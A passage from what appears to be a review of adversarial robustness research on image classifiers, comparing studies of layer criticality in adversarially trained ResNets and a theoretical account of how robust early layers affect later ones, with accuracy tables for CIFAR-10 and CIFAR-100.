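with all other layers fixed. In words, it is the most that the loss under attack can rise when the layer's weights change by up to 10% of their norm. To save time, Zhu and colleagues computed the perturbed images once on the original network and then used gradient ascent to find the most harmful weight change.

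Zhu and colleagues searched for the most harmful change to the weights of individual layers in an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The worst change to one layer in the second stage lowered robust accuracy by 2.86 points, while the worst change to a layer in the last stage lowered it by 53.03 points, almost all of the network's 53.6%. Guo and colleagues instead found that the last two blocks of their ResNet-50 were the least vulnerable. The difference may come from their method, since they removed channels at random from a normally trained network and measured clean error. As with images, a network can tolerate random changes to its weights and still fail under a much smaller change chosen to harm it.

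Zhu and colleagues then fine-tuned only the least critical layer on clean images for ten epochs. They interpolated linearly between the old and new weights and, among the points where robust accuracy fell by no more than 0.1 points, chose the one with the highest clean accuracy. Clean accuracy rose from 81.5% to 83.4%, and accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 73.6% to 75.7%. Fine-tuning other parts of the network gave similar clean accuracy but reduced robustness.

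| Layers fine-tuned | Clean accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10-C accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 73.6 | 53.6 |
| Least critical layer | 83.4 | 75.7 | 53.7 |
| Two least critical layers | 83.4 | 75.6 | 52.5 |
| Most critical layer | 83.4 | 75.4 | 52.5 |
| All layers | 83.6 | 75.5 | 52.7 |

The stable robust accuracy in the second row is partly due to the selection rule, which the last three rows evidently did not meet. The attack also used only ten steps of PGD, so it may have missed some loss of robustness. Fine-tuning the most critical layer reduced robust accuracy by only about one point, although the worst change to that layer reduced it by 53. Criticality therefore limits the possible damage within the 10% range but is a poor estimate of the damage from ordinary fine-tuning. Criticality also does not add up across layers, because fine-tuning two layers with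 low criticality did as much harm as fine-tuning the most critical one.

Zhu and colleagues take uncritical layers as evidence that adversarial training leaves some of a network's capacity unused, but they contradict themselves about how this depends on network size. In one passage, they say that the share of uncritical layers grows as networks get smaller and tasks get harder. In another, they say that harder tasks make every layer more critical and that larger networks reduce this effect. The second account fits Zhang and colleagues' results better.

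### Robust early layers in a fragile network

If some layers matter more than others, adversarial training might only be needed for part of a network. Craig, Andle and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Subnetwork Contributions to Adversarial Robustness*, asked when robust early layers protect the layers after them. Let F_a(x) be the output of the first a layers, and let y be a label of +1 or −1. They call these layers semirobust if some function G satisfies

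$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta} y\cdot G\big(F_a(x+\delta)\big)\Big]\ge\gamma_a$$

for a chosen constant γ_a. This applies Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a robustly useful feature to the inside of a network. It means that the label can still be recovered from the early layers' output under attack, but not that the later layers actually recover it.

Craig and colleagues prove that the later layers are also semirobust under two assumptions. The first is that each layer's output shares enough information with the previous layer's output. The second is that, for every allowed perturbation, each layer's output matches the labels better than the previous layer's by at least 1 + U, where U is an upper bound on a measure of dependence between the two layers.

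The second assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it already requires later layers to predict the label well under attack. The measure of dependence is never below 1, so the match y·G has to improve by at least 2 at each layer. If G returns labels of ±1, the match always lies between −1 and 1, and it can improve by 2 only if the previous layer was always wrong and therefore not semirobust. The theorem therefore requires G to return scores with a wider range.

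Their experiments show that robust early layers alone do not make a network robust. They trained each network normally, continued with adversarial training, and then restored the last four or 12 layers to their normally trained weights. The table gives percentage accuracy under AutoAttack before and after they adversarially retrained the restored layers with the early layers frozen.

| Network and dataset | All layers robust | Last 4 restored | Last 4 retrained | Last 12 restored | Last 12 retrained |
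|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 39.5 | 32.1 | 39.6 | 16.6 | 40.1 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 17.4 | 14.7 | 18.4 | 1.2 | 17.9 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 41.7 | 33.9 | 41.8 | 28.3 | 43.3 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | 20.3 | 4.7 | 21.3 | 0.1 | 21.5 |

Some of the drop may have occurred because the restored layers had been trained on the output of the original early layers, not the robust ones. Retraining them took between one and about eight epochs on average, so robust early layers seem to make the rest of the network much quicker to train. But the networks they had to match were not very robust. Guo and colleagues' similar 18-layer ResNet had 47.0% accuracy under AutoAttack after ordinary adversarial training with early stopping, 7.5 points higher than this ResNet-18's.

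The theorem relies on the amount of information shared between layers, but this measure did not distinguish robust networks from fragile ones. The normally trained later layers were much less robust than the retrained ones, yet they often shared about as much information with the layers before them. Craig and colleagues accept that this measure alone may not capture what the later layers need from the early ones.
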